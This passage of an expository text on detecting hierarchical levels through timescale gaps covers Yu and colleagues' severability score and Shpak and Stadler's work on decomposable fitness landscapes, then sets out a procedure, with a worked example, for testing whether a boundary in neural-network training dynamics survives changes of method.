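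½[0.99^t + 1 − ½(0.394)^t].

The pair's score rises from 0.75 at the start to a peak of 0.974 at step 4, then falls to 0.80 by step 50. A single state scores higher than the pair or the whole system at step 0, the pair scores highest from step 1 to step 30, and the whole system scores highest from step 31. If the crossing probability is 0.2, the pair's score peaks at only 0.84, after one step.

The best group thus depends on t. If it stays the same over a range of t, that is evidence of a level, whereas gradual growth suggests a continuum. Yu and colleagues built a random network of 256 nodes, with groups of 64 inside it and groups of 16 inside those. As t increased, the best group containing a given node went from the node alone to 16, 64 and finally all 256 nodes, and each remained the best over a range of t. On a uniform grid, the best group grew gradually.

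Yu and colleagues also prove that the score limits the error from two simplifications. The first ignores the group's effect on its surroundings up to the chosen time, and the second uses a single state to represent the whole group when modelling that effect. In both cases the error is at most proportional to 1 minus the score. They tested this on a standard model of a power network made of three linked copies of a smaller one. The three copies scored 0.75 to 0.81, and replacing one of them with a single state reproduced the full simulation well. Two arbitrarily chosen parts scored 0.61 and 0.65, and the same replacement gave much worse results.

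Groups can also overlap or leave some elements out. In a network of word associations, "nature" belonged to five groups, while some neighbouring words belonged to none. Two investigators who assigned each word to exactly one group would have to make arbitrary choices. To apply severability to a neural network, they would first have to describe its dynamics as a random walk. Yu and colleagues name strongly nonlinear systems as a remaining challenge.

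A test for nearly independent blocks can be too easy to pass, as an example from evolutionary biology shows. In *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, Shpak, Stadler and colleagues asked when a population's genotypes divide into such blocks. They represented genotypes as strings of 0s and 1s, with mutations that flip one site at a time, and expected blocks to form around fitness peaks separated by valleys. Their test required movement between blocks to be much rarer than reproduction within them. When mutation was rare enough, even a flat landscape, where all genotypes are equally fit, passed the test for any division into blocks made of a central genotype and its near neighbours.

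The flat landscape passes because the test counts unmutated offspring as staying within the block. In Yu's terms, retention is high but mixing may be poor. The relaxation times confirm this. With five sites and a mutation rate of 0.01 per site, they are roughly 50, 25, 16, 12 and 10 generations. Reducing the mutation rate to 0.001 makes them all about ten times as long, so no gap appears.

Landscapes with peaks allow fewer divisions. If there are two high peaks and fitness is low everywhere else, each block must contain a peak, so there can be only two blocks. The peaks also must not differ too much in fitness, because otherwise the descendants of the fitter one spread over the whole landscape before the other block has settled.

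Shpak and colleagues also found that some higher-level units do not need a timescale gap. In one simulation, a sharp peak competed with a slightly lower plateau whose neighbouring genotypes were also fit. At a mutation rate of 0.1, the plateau won because of these neighbours, so the two regions were in effect competing as wholes, even though the block approximation was poor. At a rate of 0.001, the approximation was accurate, but the sharp peak won. Failing a test for timescale gaps therefore rules out only one kind of level.

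### A check that a boundary can fail

Two investigators can agree on a boundary if its description includes the variables, the window, the metric and the threshold. Different choices can give different boundaries, each of which can still be objective. Similarly, the number of tall buildings in a city depends on how tall a building must be to count, but two surveyors who both use 100 metres should get the same number.

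However, two investigators can agree in this way on an arbitrary boundary. Anyone who is told to cut a power-law spectrum at rank 100 can reproduce the cut, although rank 101 would be just as good. A useful boundary should also remain when the choices behind it change within reason. A researcher could check this using a training log with checkpoints, optimizer states and batch order.

1. Write down the claim before measuring anything: which variables are on each side, over which part of training, in which units and metric, and with what minimum ratio. Name the summary of the fast part that is supposed to affect the slow part.

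2. Load a checkpoint and make two copies. Displace one of them slightly along a single direction, then train both on the same batches. The relaxation time is the number of updates until the difference along that direction has shrunk to 37%. Using the same batches removes much of the noise. Include directions of intermediate curvature, because measuring only the steepest and flattest would create a gap by selection.

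3. Hold the slow part fixed and check that the fast part settles, at least to a steady average. Then predict the next changes in the slow part from the summary alone, and again with details of the fast part added.

4. Repeat the measurements with the changes in the table.

| Change | Result that counts against the boundary |
|---|---|
| Measure twice as many directions | New relaxation times fall inside the gap |
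| Halve and double the window | The dividing line moves with the window |
| Halve and double the minimum ratio | A boundary appears or disappears |
| Convert updates to tokens and seconds | The ratio falls below the minimum |
| Rescale a layer without changing the function | Only one version has the gap |
| Add details to the summary | Predictions on unused data improve |
| Use later checkpoints from the stated period | Variables change sides, or the fast part stops settling |
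| Give the log and the written claim to a second investigator | The two assign many variables to different sides |

If a gap disappears after rescaling, it may still be a fact about that run, but the researcher can no longer attribute it to the function the network computes. A new relaxation time in the middle of the gap is a more serious failure because it directly contradicts condition 1.

Suppose the first measurements give relaxation times of 8, 12, 20, 900, 1,500 and 4,000 updates, and the claim requires a gap of at least a factor of 10. The gap from 20 to 900 is a factor of 45, while neighbouring times on either side differ by less than a factor of 3. The researcher then measures six more directions and finds one with a relaxation time of 130 updates. The widest remaining gap is a factor of about 7, so the claim fails. The researcher may propose a new boundary with a minimum factor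 of 5, but should test it on a different run because it was chosen using these measurements.
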